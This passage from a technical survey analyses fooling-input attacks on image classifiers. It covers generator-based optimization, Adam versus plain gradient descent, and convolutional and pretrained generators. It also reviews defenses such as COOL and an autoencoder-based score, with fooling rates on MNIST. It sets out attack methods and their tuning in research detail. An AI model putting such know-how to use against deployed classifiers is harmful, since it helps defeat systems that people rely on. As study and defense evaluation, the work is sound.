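where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, $10^{-8}$ by default. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, show that the size of each step is roughly bounded by $\eta$, and that the ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is commonly close to 1 or −1. They also show that multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the step unchanged, because the constant cancels in the ratio.

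That cancellation gives a second equivalence for the one-layer generator. The gradient of each weight is $\delta_i z_j$, and $z_j$ is a constant, so it cancels. All 784 weights leading to pixel $i$ then move by the same amount, and so does the bias. If $r_i$ is Adam's ratio for $\delta_i$, and $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore, the pre-activation changes by

$$\Delta u_i = -\eta\, r_i \Big(\sum_j z_j + 1\Big).$$

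This is Adam applied directly to the pre-activations, with a learning rate of $\eta(\sum_j z_j + 1)$. The 784 inputs sum to about 392, so each pre-activation moves by up to about $0.00001 \times 393 \approx 0.004$ per update.

In the two-pixel example, Adam's first step would move both pre-activations by $0.5 \times (1.4 + 1) = 1.2$, even though one gradient is 1.5 times the other. Confidence would rise to 81.7% instead of 62.7%.

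The difference is far greater on MNIST, where each pixel's gradient is small. Suppose again that the logit gap has a slope of 0.05 or −0.05 with respect to every pixel, and that the attack starts from mid-grey with ten classes tied. Each $\delta_i$ then has a size of $0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.25 \approx 0.011$. Plain gradient descent changes each pre-activation by 0.00003, while Adam changes it by 0.004, about 130 times as much. The first plain update widens the logit gap by 0.0003, and 90% confidence requires a gap of 4.39. Adam would need around 200 updates to reach it. Because the steps shrink, plain descent would need more than 40,000, four times the budget, so the trial would count as a failure.

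### Which optimizer the experiments used

Neither paper makes clear which optimizer was used to train the generator. Kardan and Stanley give the generator's learning rate but don't name its optimizer. Spigler writes in the main text that the attack used stochastic gradient descent on the generator's parameters. "Stochastic" normally refers to drawing random batches of training data, but this generator has only one input, so there are no batches to draw. In the appendix, Spigler writes that all models in the paper except one (a support vector machine) were trained with "Stochastic Gradient Descent" using "the Adam algorithm", at a learning rate of 0.001. The generator's main learning rate was 0.00001, and it's unclear whether Spigler counted the generator among these models.

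The reported number of updates is weak evidence for Adam over plain descent. Spigler's ordinary network took 63.5 updates on average to pass the 90% threshold. Under the same simplified assumptions, plain descent would need a slope of about 1.3 for every pixel to be that fast, while Adam would need about 0.17. A slope of 1.3 is hard to believe, because brightening any one of the 784 pixels from black to white would then change the odds between two classes by a factor of nearly four. The evidence is weak because real slopes vary a lot from pixel to pixel, and plain descent benefits more than Adam from a few steep ones.

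Anyone who repeats the experiment should report the optimizer along with the learning rate, because using the same rate of 0.00001 with the other optimizer could make the same target network look much easier or harder to fool.

### The claimed advantages

Kardan and Stanley claim three advantages for the generator: it avoids constrained optimization, its architecture can impose useful constraints on the images, and standard machine learning packages already provide almost all of its parts.

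The claim about constrained optimization holds for a single layer because of the sigmoid. Carlini and Wagner's change of variables uses a sigmoid for the same purpose without a generator.

A generator is also convenient because it is an ordinary layer, so a package can attach it to the target network and train it like any other. Still, an attacker can get the same result by training just 784 numbers and passing them through a sigmoid. To match the generator's starting images, the attacker would draw those numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.58, assuming Glorot initialization and zero biases. The learning rate would be 0.0026 for plain gradient descent or 0.0039 for Adam. The generator has 615,440 trainable numbers, and Adam stores two running averages for each, so the simpler version also saves over a million stored values. Either version runs easily on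 a modern computer, so the main benefit of the simpler one is that its learning rate directly controls how much each update changes the pixel values before the sigmoid.

A single fully connected layer lacks the architectural advantage of a convolutional generator, which is Kardan and Stanley's example. A convolutional generator builds an image from small repeated patterns, so the image tends to have some properties of natural images. The single layer can produce any image with pixels strictly between 0 and 1, because its biases alone can set every pre-activation to any value. Its updates do not favor smooth images either, because each pixel changes according to its own gradient, regardless of its neighbors. Kardan and Stanley likewise attribute only one constraint to the single layer, the range of the pixels. They also tried generators with several layers and found that the single layer worked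 fastest.

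## Deeper, convolutional and pretrained generators

Training a one-layer generator is equivalent to running gradient descent on the pre-activations. Adding a second layer breaks the equivalence, because the inputs to the last layer then change during training. Kardan and Stanley found that a single layer was fastest, but they give no figures, and "fastest" could mean fewest updates or least computing time. A rough calculation suggests that the single layer is faster by both measures. With a hidden layer of 784 sigmoid units, Glorot initialization and plain gradient descent, the first update acts on the pre-activations like a learning rate of about $225\eta$, compared with $262\eta$ for the single layer. The deeper generator also has twice as many weights, so each update takes more computation.

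Extra layers help when the architecture makes some images easier to reach than others, or when the generator is already trained to produce realistic pictures. Researchers use the word "generator" for three setups. Kardan and Stanley optimize new weights for every fooling input. Other attackers train the weights once, then generate a new attack from each random input. Others freeze the weights of a pretrained image generator and optimize only its input, known as the code.

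### How shared weights favor some images

In a fully connected layer, every pixel has its own weights and moves according to its own gradient. A convolutional layer instead computes every pixel with the same small filter, which slides across the input. If $p_i$ is the 3 by 3 patch of the input around pixel $i$, the pre-activation is $u_i = w \cdot p_i + b$, so a single filter has only nine weights and a bias. The gradient for these ten numbers adds up contributions from all the pixels. With $\delta_j$ as the gradient for the pre-activation of pixel $j$, one step of gradient descent changes pixel $i$ by

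$$\Delta u_i = -\eta \sum_j \delta_j\,(p_i \cdot p_j + 1).$$

In a convolutional layer, every pixel's gradient affects every other pixel, and pixels with similar patches move together. The layer can easily repeat a texture across the image but can't freely change one pixel on its own.

Many convolutional generators also build the image at low resolution and enlarge it in stages, which favors smooth images. Suppose a generator makes a row of four pixels by adding two coarse values, each copied to two neighboring pixels, to four fine values, one per pixel. The learning rate is 0.1, and the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is (1, 1, −1, −1). In one step, each fine value changes by 0.1. Each coarse value changes by 0.2 because its gradient is the sum of the gradients of its two pixels, so every pixel moves by 0.3. If the negative gradient is instead (1, −1, 1, −1), the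 gradients cancel in the coarse values and every pixel moves by only 0.1. The generator can produce either pattern exactly, but it reaches the smooth one three times as fast.

### The deep image prior

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, showed how strong this preference can be in a network with no training on other images. They feed fixed random noise $z$ into a convolutional network with about two million random weights $\theta$, then adjust the weights until the output matches one chosen image $x_0$:

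$$\min_\theta \; \|f_\theta(z) - x_0\|^2 .$$

The setup is the same as in a fooling generator network, except that the goal is a particular picture instead of a target class. The targets were four pictures: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The network could eventually fit even noise, but the error fell much faster for the two unshuffled photographs.

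Stopping early can therefore clean up a damaged picture. On a standard set of nine noisy color images, 1,800 updates gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.22 decibels (higher is better). Averaging the outputs of late updates over two runs raised the ratio to 31.00, close to the 31.42 of a leading method designed to remove noise. When fitted to a heavily compressed cartoon, the network reproduced most of the picture without the blocky artifacts after 2,400 updates, but by 50,000 it had reproduced the artifacts too.

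Ulyanov and colleagues also searched for images that produce the same internal activations as a given photograph in AlexNet, an early photograph classifier. They warn that an unrestricted search can find unnatural images on which the classifier's behavior is "in principle unspecified". Their results with the untrained generator often remained interpretable. A longer version, Ulyanov (2017), reports that the method also finds images that strongly activate a chosen unit, a task very close to a fooling attack.

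This complicates Kardan and Stanley's suggestion that a convolutional generator could give fooling inputs some properties of natural images. Static is an obvious candidate for a fooling input, but a convolutional generator is slow to produce it. And the more natural the output looks, the more likely a person is to recognize something in it. The generator's bias toward natural-looking images may even help defenders. *Exploring Properties of the Deep Image Prior* tests the deep image prior as a defense against adversarial examples and finds some evidence that its early outputs lack the fragile patterns such attacks exploit.

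### Fitting convolutional weights to one attack

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, used freshly initialized convolutional weights to make adversarial examples. Their generator $G_\theta$ shrinks a noise map $N$ and enlarges it again, using five layers with 3 by 3 filters and 128 channels each, plus connections that skip between matching layers. For each photograph $x$, they train a new set of weights with Adam to minimize

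$$J_f(G_\theta(N),\, y) + \lambda\,\|G_\theta(N) - x\|_2^2, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-5}.$$

The first term measures the squared distance between the classifier's softmax output and the one-hot vector for a randomly chosen wrong class $y$. The second term keeps the generated image close to the photograph, and a fooling attack would drop it.

They attacked two photograph classifiers, VGG-19 and Inception v3, with 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each category. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong label, however low its confidence. The table shows success rates on VGG-19, before and after slight changes to the finished image. The visibility column comes from a separate study in which online workers judged which of two altered images was closer to the original.

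| Attack | Unchanged | Rotated up to 0.5° | Rescaled up to 0.5% | JPEG at 80% quality | Generator's changes judged more visible | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional generator | 100% | 45% | 65% | 63% | – | 4.49 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 5% | 7% | 7% | 78% | 1.87 |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change) | 98% | 37% | 48% | 57% | 59% | 0.02 |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps, large limit | 100% | 76% | 84% | 99% | 8% | 0.02 |

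The generator's images kept fooling the classifier after these changes far more often than Carlini and Wagner's, but the workers usually found them more visibly altered. Larger alterations to a photograph tend to be sturdier whatever method makes them, as the last row suggests. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting that increases confidence by allowing a larger alteration, and Gittings and colleagues don't report varying it, so the results don't show how much of the robustness comes from the convolutional architecture. On Inception v3, the generator succeeded on 93% of unchanged images, against 99% for Carlini and Wagner.

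Gittings and colleagues also made adversarial patches, which are stickers that cause a wrong label when pasted onto a photograph. A mask $M$ equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and the attacker minimizes

$$J_f\big(M \odot G_\theta(N) + (1-M)\odot x,\; y\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They dropped the reconstruction term, so nothing required the patch to look like any particular image. For each of ten randomly chosen target classes, they trained one patch on 999 photographs and pasted it at random positions on test images. The patches did about as well as an established sticker attack and better than a pasted photograph of the target object. If the mask covered the whole image, the photograph would vanish from the formula, leaving a fooling generator network with convolutional layers.

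In *Towards a Better Understanding of Deep Neural Networks Representations*, Despraz, Gomez and colleagues (2017) placed an untrained convolutional generator in front of VGG-16, kept the classifier fixed and optimized 5,240,841 values to activate one class as strongly as possible. They report that people could easily interpret most of the images, although the colors were unrealistic and class patterns often repeated across the whole picture.

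This is the best evidence here on how convolutional layers affect a fooling attack, and it suggests that they often make the attack fail. The evidence is limited because Despraz and colleagues wanted interpretable pictures, so they added heavy noise to the generator's input and penalized oversaturated colors. They also judged the images on their own and maximized the class unit's raw activation, without reporting softmax confidence. A less carefully tuned convolutional generator might produce more images that nobody can recognize.

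### Training the weights once

*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trained a generator on many random inputs instead of one, so that each new draw of ten numbers between −1 and 1 gives a new perturbation. The perturbations are universal, meaning that an attacker can add any of them to almost any photograph to fool the classifier. The main part of the loss is $-\log(1 - q'_c)$, where $q'_c$ is the classifier's probability for the photograph's original label after the perturbation is added. This part falls as that probability falls. A second part rewards perturbations that lead to different softmax outputs, to stop the generator from producing the same pattern every time.

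Mopuri and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. On average, a perturbation changed VGG-F's label for 94.1% of the photographs, VGG-16's for 77.6% and ResNet-152's for 87.2%. They call these percentages fooling rates, but the percentages can't be compared with Kardan and Stanley's rates, which measure how often classifiers gave confident labels to meaningless images rather than how often labels changed on recognizable photographs.

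Ding, Thakur and Li (2020) came closer to fooling inputs with *AdvFoolGen*. Their generator receives a photograph plus an extra channel of noise, compresses them into a short code and produces a new image. Its training loss has four parts, which keep the codes close to a normal distribution, keep the output near the photograph, make the output hard to distinguish from real images, and push the classifier toward the two classes it considers least likely. They describe the results as between adversarial and fooling images, obviously distorted but keeping some of the original colors and shapes.

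Depending on the stage of training, the attack changed the label on 68.5% to 78.4% of CIFAR-10 images and on 95.4% to 97.7% of images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. These rates are hard to interpret because the distortion may have removed the original object, in which case a changed label is not clearly a mistake. Ding and colleagues accept that keeping the original labels would be unfair when testing defenses. They also describe the attack as black-box, but it's unclear how the generator could learn from the classifier's outputs by backpropagation without gradients through the classifier.

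An attacker who only wants to change labels may not need a large generator. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) trained 3 by 3 image filters, modeled on classic edge detectors, that altered photographs enough to mislead various networks 30% to 80% of the time. The filters have about 100,000 times fewer parameters than comparable generative attacks and need only one pass over the image.

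### Searching the code of a pretrained generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that other researchers had trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the internal activations of a classifier called CaffeNet. They froze both the generator $G$ and the network under study, and searched for a code $y$ that maximizes

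$$\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|, \qquad \lambda = 0.005,$$

where $\Phi_h$ is the activation of the chosen unit, such as the output for "candle". They also kept each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations of its usual activation, which greatly improved the pictures. The results were often realistic objects. Codes from CaffeNet's early layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from a later, fully connected layer gave coherent scenes. The pictures got worse when the network under study had a very different design from CaffeNet.

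If this search targets "banana" and finds a clear picture of a banana, the classifier is right to label it "banana", even with 99.99% confidence, so the picture is not a fooling input. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues added the generator to avoid the "fooling" images that an unrestricted search finds. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was, so a high score can't be used to tell a recognizable banana from meaningless texture.

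For the classes "crib" and "cradle", both the untrained generator from Despraz and colleagues and a pretrained version produced images of a baby. The classifier's label for these images is wrong or at least incomplete, but a person can recognize the baby, so they aren't fooling inputs either. The babies probably appear because the classifier's training photographs of cribs often contain them. The pretrained version, which optimized only 3,200 code values, showed such biases more strongly, even though its generator had learned only from photographs of dogs.

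In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) searched for images that people and a classifier would label differently. They trained a generator to draw any requested digit, then looked for input codes whose drawings still resembled, say, a 3 but were classified by the target network as another digit. They attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defenses, which guarantee that no sufficiently small change to a given image can alter its label, but don't cover digits drawn from scratch.

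Every image they kept had fooled the classifier, so the remaining test was whether a majority of five online workers saw the intended digit. The majority saw it in 86.6% of the images against one defense and 88.8% against the other, but in only 48.3% and 57.3% when the intended digit was a 1. The images that failed this test are a mixed group. An image that the workers found illegible but the classifier labeled with confidence would be a fooling input. If the workers read the image as the digit the classifier reported, the classifier was right and the generator had drawn the wrong digit.

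| Method | What the attacker optimizes | Images needed | What keeps values in range | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kardan and Stanley | One layer's weights, for each input | None | Sigmoid on each pixel | Nothing close to a real digit |
| Despraz and colleagues, untrained | All the generator's weights, for each class | None | Penalty on oversaturated colors | Usually the target class |
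| Gittings and colleagues, whole image | Convolutional weights, for each photograph | The photograph to alter | Closeness to the photograph | The original photograph |
| Mopuri and colleagues | Weights, once per target network | 10,000 photographs | Scaled tanh, which limits each change to ±10 | The original photograph with faint noise |
| Ding and colleagues | Weights, once per target network | A training set of photographs | Closeness to the photograph | A distorted version of the original |
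| Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues | The code, for each class | ImageNet, to train the generator | Generator trained on real photographs | Usually the target class |
| Song and colleagues | The code, for each image | All of MNIST, to train the generator | Generator trained on real digits | Usually a digit the classifier misreads |

An image close to a real photograph has pixels roughly in the valid range, but some may fall outside it. A tanh that limits only the perturbation may not prevent this either. On a scale of 0 to 255, adding a perturbation of 10 to a pixel at 250 gives 260. An attacker who relies on either limit should clip the finished image and check the classifier's output again.

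### Recent work on larger vision models

Researchers still use pretrained generators to make adversarial examples. *ScoreAdv* (2025) and *TAIGen* (2025) both use diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. Other recent work produces recognizable pictures without a generator network by changing how the attacker describes the image.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, write an image as a sum of components $P_r$ at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

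$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

They optimize all the components at once so that the image matches a text description according to CLIP, a family of models that score how well images and texts match. The tanh keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, as a sigmoid would.

With a component at every size, the attacker adjusts about 11.3 million numbers to set 150,528 color values. The one-layer generator has a similar excess of parameters, but its extra numbers only change the size of the step, while these also change its direction because neighboring pixels share them. Each number in the single-pixel component controls one color across all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those pixels. They reinforce each other when the attack requires brightening the whole image, but mostly cancel when it requires static.

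Fort and Whitaker illustrate the effect with three versions of one search. Optimizing the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Using several CLIP models, and randomly shifting the image and adding noise to it at each step, gave some structure. Adding the multi-resolution components gave a natural-looking picture. This is a single comparison without ratings from viewers, but it fits the arithmetic. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also constrains the image, and produces typical images of a class from vision transformers, a newer type of classifier, without a dataset or a generative model.

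In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the multi-resolution method to Gemma 3, a model that processes both text and images. For more than 100 concepts, they took the model's internal representation of a word and searched for an image with a similar representation. They then asked GPT-5 to name what each image showed. When they gave it the category, for example by asking which animal was in the image, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons in images made from Gemma's first layer. Without that hint, it reliably recognized only animals.

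The hint can turn a vague resemblance into a correct answer, just as a list of labels can when people judge fooling images. GPT-5's answers are also only a stand-in for human judgment. Wybitul and colleagues treat the unrecognized images as inconclusive because the search may have failed. The experiment didn't measure confidence in any class, so even a close match in representation wouldn't make these images fooling inputs.

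Most of this recent work treats unrecognizable images as a failure. Gupta and colleagues want such images, but they produce them by changing pixels directly, without a generator.

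## Fooling rates on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Kardan and Stanley ran 200 trials against each classifier and counted the successes to compare how easy fooling inputs were to find, since a single success shows only that one exists. Spigler repeated the test with a new defense, a second threshold and a second dataset. The results date from 2016 to 2019 and concern small convolutional networks, so they are better evidence about the defenses of that period than about current classifiers.

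### The protocol

The attacker runs 20 trials for each of the ten classes, each with a new random input and a budget of 10,000 updates. Kardan and Stanley used only the 99% threshold, and Spigler added one at 90%. The fooling rate at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$F(\tau) = \frac{\text{trials that pass } \tau \text{ within 10,000 updates}}{200}.$$

A rate of 4.5% means nine successes in 200 trials. All the trials attack the same trained network, so another network with the same design but different random starting weights could have a different rate.

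Both papers also report an average number of updates, which is harder to interpret because a failed trial never reaches the threshold and so has no update count. Spigler evidently left failures out. One network in the results below has a fooling rate of 4.5% and an average of 313 updates, but counting each of its 191 failures as 10,000 updates would have put the average above 9,500. Leaving out failures makes a resistant network look easier to fool than it is, since the average includes only the easiest trials. Kardan and Stanley don't say whether they counted failures.

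The protocol includes no test of whether people can recognize the images. Kardan and Stanley looked at their own images and report that none came close to a real digit.

### Why COOL's scores are strict

COOL gives each class ten output units with a training target of 1/10 each, all under one softmax, and scores the class by their scaled product:

$$S = 10^{10}\, p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{10} = (10p_1)(10p_2)\cdots(10p_{10}).$$

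Ten positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal. So if the softmax outputs of the ten units sum to $T$, then $S \le T^{10}$, with equality only if every unit outputs $T/10$. A high score therefore requires $T$ to be close to 100% and the ten outputs to be nearly equal.

| Outputs of the ten units | Combined share | COOL score |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
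| All at 0.099 | 99% | 90.4% |
| One at 0.11, one at 0.09, eight at 0.10 | 100% | 99% |
| One at 0.12, one at 0.08, eight at 0.10 | 100% | 96% |
| Five at 0.12, five at 0.08 | 100% | 81.5% |
| One at 0.55, nine at 0.05 | 100% | 1.1% |

The middle column shows what the confidence would be if each class's score were the sum of its ten outputs. 99% confidence is a much stricter requirement for COOL than for an ordinary network, because even when the ten outputs agree perfectly, their combined share must be about 99.9%. COOL's 90% requires 98.95%, so it is the closest match to an ordinary network's 99%.

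The required agreement is also easy to express in logits. When the other nine classes have almost no share, a short expansion gives

$$\ln S \approx -5v,$$

where $v$ is the variance of the ten logits for the class. A score of 99% then requires a standard deviation below about 0.045, and a score of 90% requires one below about 0.145. An attacker who wants to fool COOL has to raise ten logits together and keep them nearly level.

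Kardan and Stanley expected the units to agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere, because the units start from different random weights and training gives them equal targets only on the training images. They argued that the shared softmax also keeps the units from becoming copies of one another. Close to a training image, the ten outputs add up to about 1, so raising one lowers the others.

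Kardan and Stanley's tests on points from two concentric circles support this. A conventional network assigned the whole plane to one class or the other, but COOL confined each class to a band around its circle and assigned the middle to neither. When they removed the shared softmax, both classes spread out again. Depth weakened the defense, since a COOL network with five hidden layers sometimes assigned part of the middle to a class.

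The online article *The Competitive Overcomplete Output Layer* describes an independent reimplementation that gave far less protection. On random inputs, its MNIST network's ten class scores still added up to more than 0.995 on average. The sum would have been much lower if the units within each class had given different outputs on noise. The article calls the name "competitive" slightly misleading because the gradient only pushes each unit for the correct class toward its 1/10 share. After training, the units for a class were so similar that discarding nine of the ten barely changed the classifier's performance.

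Raising the standard deviation of the starting weights from 0.1 to 1.0 restored some of the disagreement. It cut the average sum on random inputs to 0.350, while accuracy fell from 99.42% to 99.06%. Kardan and Stanley had also found that high-variance starting weights in the output layer were enough to keep the units diverse.

The two implementations also use different scales. The article multiplies the geometric mean of the ten outputs by ten. The result is the tenth root of Kardan and Stanley's score, so a class score of 0.995 on the article's scale is only $0.995^{10} = 0.951$ on theirs, too low to pass a 99% threshold. The same network could therefore look almost unprotected against random noise on the article's scale and immune to it on Kardan and Stanley's.

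### The results of 2016

Kardan and Stanley trained two MNIST networks that differed only in the output layer.

| Network | Accuracy on real digits | Fooling rate at 99% | Average updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.14% | 100% | Under 13 |
| COOL | 99.18% | 47% | Over 5,000 |

COOL's fooling rate varied by digit. The generator failed in all 20 trials for the digit 1 and succeeded in 94 of the 180 trials for the other nine digits (52%). Kardan and Stanley suggest that choosing the number of units separately for each class might work better than using ten for every class.

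Both networks were also tested on plain random noise, without a generator. The ordinary network confidently labeled the noise "8" more than 60% of the time, while noise never fooled COOL. So some of the ordinary network's trials for the digit 8 probably began at or near success, which would have helped keep its average low.

Kardan and Stanley took the rise in average updates from 13 to 5,000 as a sign that the regions of high confidence had shrunk drastically. Whether the rise supports this depends on how they counted failed trials. If each of COOL's 106 failures counted as 10,000 updates, the average would be 5,300 even if every successful trial had finished immediately. The fooling rate is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how many updates are assigned to a failure.

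A larger gap in the evidence is that the 2016 results don't show how many real digits score above 99%, the threshold a fooling input has to pass. The 99.18% accuracy counts a digit as correct if COOL gives the right class the highest score, however low that score is. Since COOL's scoring is so strict, some real digits must miss the 99% threshold.

### Thresholded accuracy

Spigler closed this gap by applying the same threshold to real images. If $N$ is the number of test images, thresholded accuracy is

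$$A(\tau) = \frac{\text{test images classified correctly with confidence above } \tau}{N}.$$

The fooling rate needs to be reported with the thresholded accuracy because a trivial defense can reduce the fooling rate to 0%. Capping an ordinary classifier's confidence at 98% never changes the reported class, so plain accuracy stays the same. At a 99% threshold, no fooling input can succeed, but no real digit can pass either, so the fooling rate and the thresholded accuracy are both 0%. At a 90% threshold, the cap has no effect. For the ordinary network that Spigler tested, the cap would give a fooling rate of 0% at the 99% threshold and 100% at the 90% threshold.

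Less obvious changes of scale have the same effect. COOL has a "softness" setting, an exponent applied to the class score after the multiplication, which Kardan and Stanley left at 1 in their fooling test. An exponent of 0.1 would turn the score into the article's geometric mean. A threshold of 99% would then accept every input that scores above 90.4% on the original scale. The network would classify every image as before, but its fooling rate and thresholded accuracy could both rise.

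Kardan and Stanley suggest choosing the softness so that a network's average score matches its accuracy. For example, a network with an average score of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70% would need a softness of 3.385, because $0.9^{3.385} \approx 0.7$. Their fooling test did not use this adjustment, so a score of 99% does not mean the same thing for the two networks. A fair comparison would use fooling rates measured at thresholds where both classifiers accept the same share of real images.

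### The autoencoder score

Spigler's autoencoder score measures whether an input resembles the training data. It comes from a denoising autoencoder, which receives an image with added noise and learns to output the clean original. For MNIST, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Let $r(x)$ be the autoencoder's output for an input $x$. If the noise is weak, a well-trained denoising autoencoder satisfies

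$$r(x) - x \approx \sigma^2\, \nabla \ln p(x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p(x)$ is the density of the training data around $x$. The autoencoder moves each input toward places where training examples are more common. At a peak of the density the gradient is zero, so the output equals the input. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that the input lies away from any peak.

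Fruit weights give a simple case. Suppose half the training fruit weigh exactly 1 kg and half weigh 3 kg, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. The reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error is then

$$r(x) = 1 + \frac{2}{1+e^{-8(x-2)}}.$$

| Weight on the scale | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 kg | 1.00 kg | 0.10 kg |
| 1.9 kg | 1.62 kg | 0.28 kg |
| 2.0 kg | 2.00 kg | 0 |
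| 2.1 kg | 2.38 kg | 0.28 kg |
| 50 kg | 3.00 kg | 47 kg |

The 50 kg object, which an ordinary classifier would confidently label a watermelon, now has an enormous error. This assumes an ideal autoencoder, since training doesn't determine a real one's output at 50 kg. The 2 kg fruit is still a problem because its error is zero even though no training example weighs 2 kg. The pulls toward 1 kg and 3 kg cancel.

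Spigler deals with such points by adding a second factor, $\Gamma(x)$, based on the curvature of $\ln p(x)$. The table shows the difference that the curvature captures. Near 1 kg, the autoencoder moves weights toward 1. Near 2 kg, it moves them away from 2, so 2 kg is a trough of the density and not a peak. The full score and the corrected outputs are

$$\tilde c(x) = s(x)\,\Gamma(x), \qquad \tilde y_i = \tilde c(x)\, y_i ,$$

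where $s(x)$ falls as the reconstruction error grows and $y_i$ is the classifier's softmax output for class $i$. The corrected outputs add up to $\tilde c(x)$ instead of 1, which leaves room for "none of these". Spigler cautions that the score was not designed as an estimate of a probability.

On a toy problem with three ring-shaped classes in a plane, the uncorrected classifier divided the whole plane among the three classes, while the corrected classifier gave high scores only on and around the rings.

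To see what a threshold demands of the autoencoder, suppose that $s(x) = e^{-\alpha E(x)}$, where $E$ is the mean squared error per pixel and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the score falls. If the classifier's own output and $\Gamma$ are both 1, an input passes the threshold $\tau$ when

$$E(x) < \frac{-\ln \tau}{\alpha}.$$

Spigler's experiments used a different $\alpha$ for each threshold. With this form of $s$, the settings translate as follows.

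| Test | $\alpha$ | Largest permitted $E$ | Equivalent error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 90% | 20 | 0.0053 | 0.073 |
| MNIST, 99% | 3 | 0.0034 | 0.058 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 99% | 2 | 0.0050 | 0.071 |

The last column is the square root of $E$, on the scale from 0 to 1. The real limits are tighter, because the classifier's output is never quite 1. If that output is 99.5%, the permitted $E$ for MNIST at 99% halves to 0.0017.

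The autoencoder's results at 90% and 99% describe two differently tuned defenses, because $\alpha$ was 20 at the first threshold and 3 at the second, whereas each of the other networks was the same at both thresholds. Keeping $\alpha$ at 20 for the 99% threshold would have cut the permitted error to 0.0005, about a tenth of the limit at 90%, and many real digits would probably have missed the threshold. With $\alpha$ at 3, the limit at 90% would have risen to 0.035, allowing the attacker's inputs much larger errors.

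### Spigler's results on MNIST

Spigler built three models on the same convolutional network and trained each for 100 passes through the data. The first is the plain network, the second adds a COOL layer with ten units per class, and the third adds a decoder that turns the classifier's hidden layers into an autoencoder. The numbers in brackets are average numbers of updates.

| Model | Plain accuracy | Thresholded accuracy, 90% | Fooling rate, 90% | Thresholded accuracy, 99% | Fooling rate, 99% |
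|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.35% | 99.23% | 100% (63.5) | 99% | 99% (187.1) |
| COOL | 99.33% | 98.10% | 34.5% (238.8) | 93.54% | 4.5% (313.4) |
| Autoencoder | 98.98% | 98.11% | 0% | 96.8% | 0% |

The earlier paper did not report how many correctly classified digits COOL rejects at a 99% threshold. COOL classified 9,933 of the 10,000 test digits correctly, but only 9,354 of those scored above 99%, so it rejected the other 579. The autoencoder model rejected about 218 correctly classified digits, and the ordinary network about 35.

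In the 90% columns, COOL and the autoencoder model accepted almost the same share of real digits (98.10% and 98.11%), but the generator fooled COOL in 69 of 200 trials and the autoencoder model in none. At 99%, the autoencoder model did better on both measures. Stricter scoring alone therefore does not explain its advantage over COOL, at least against this attack.

The comparison with the ordinary network is less complete because its threshold could have been raised further. It still accepted about 99% of real digits at the stricter threshold. A threshold of 99.9% or 99.99% might have lowered its thresholded accuracy to the level of the defenses, and might have lowered its fooling rate as well. A fair test of either defense would include the threshold at which the accuracies match. The gap in fooling rates is so large that a higher threshold alone probably wouldn't close it, but the table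 can't rule that out.

Spigler also tried separate decoder weights instead of reusing the classifier's weights in transposed form. This slightly improved accuracy, and the generator again failed in every trial. Accuracy was 99.14% without a threshold and 98.41% with a 90% threshold.

The autoencoder's fooling rates of 0% came from a generator whose loss ignored the autoencoder score. When the generator aimed directly at the corrected outputs, the rate at 99% rose from 0% to 1%. The attack was more relevant to COOL, because lowering the generator's loss also raises COOL's score. The autoencoder's 0% and COOL's 4.5% therefore measure slightly different things.

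### The disagreement over COOL

The two papers used the same attack, dataset and 99% threshold, but one reports a fooling rate of 47% for COOL and the other 4.5%. Spigler traced most of the difference to the hidden units, which were ReLUs in Spigler's main experiments and sigmoid units in Kardan and Stanley's. Spigler therefore retrained all three models with sigmoid units and attacked them again at the 99% threshold.

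| Model | Hidden units | Thresholded accuracy | Fooling rate | Average updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | ReLU | 99% | 99% | 187.1 |
| Ordinary network | Sigmoid | 98.39% | 91% | 519.2 |
| COOL | ReLU | 93.54% | 4.5% | 313.4 |
| COOL | Sigmoid | 96.55% | 95.5% | 2,203.9 |
| Autoencoder | ReLU | 96.8% | 0% | – |
| Autoencoder | Sigmoid | 96.58% | 0% | – |

The generator fooled the sigmoid version of COOL in 191 of 200 trials, more often than it fooled the ordinary network with sigmoid units. COOL still slowed the attack, since successful trials took about four times as many updates. But it did not reduce the fooling rate, the main measure in both papers, in this setting.

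Neither paper explains why the hidden units should matter so much. One possible reason is the agreement that COOL needs. Let $h$ be the outputs of the last hidden layer, which has 400 units in these networks. The difference between the logits of two units for the same class is

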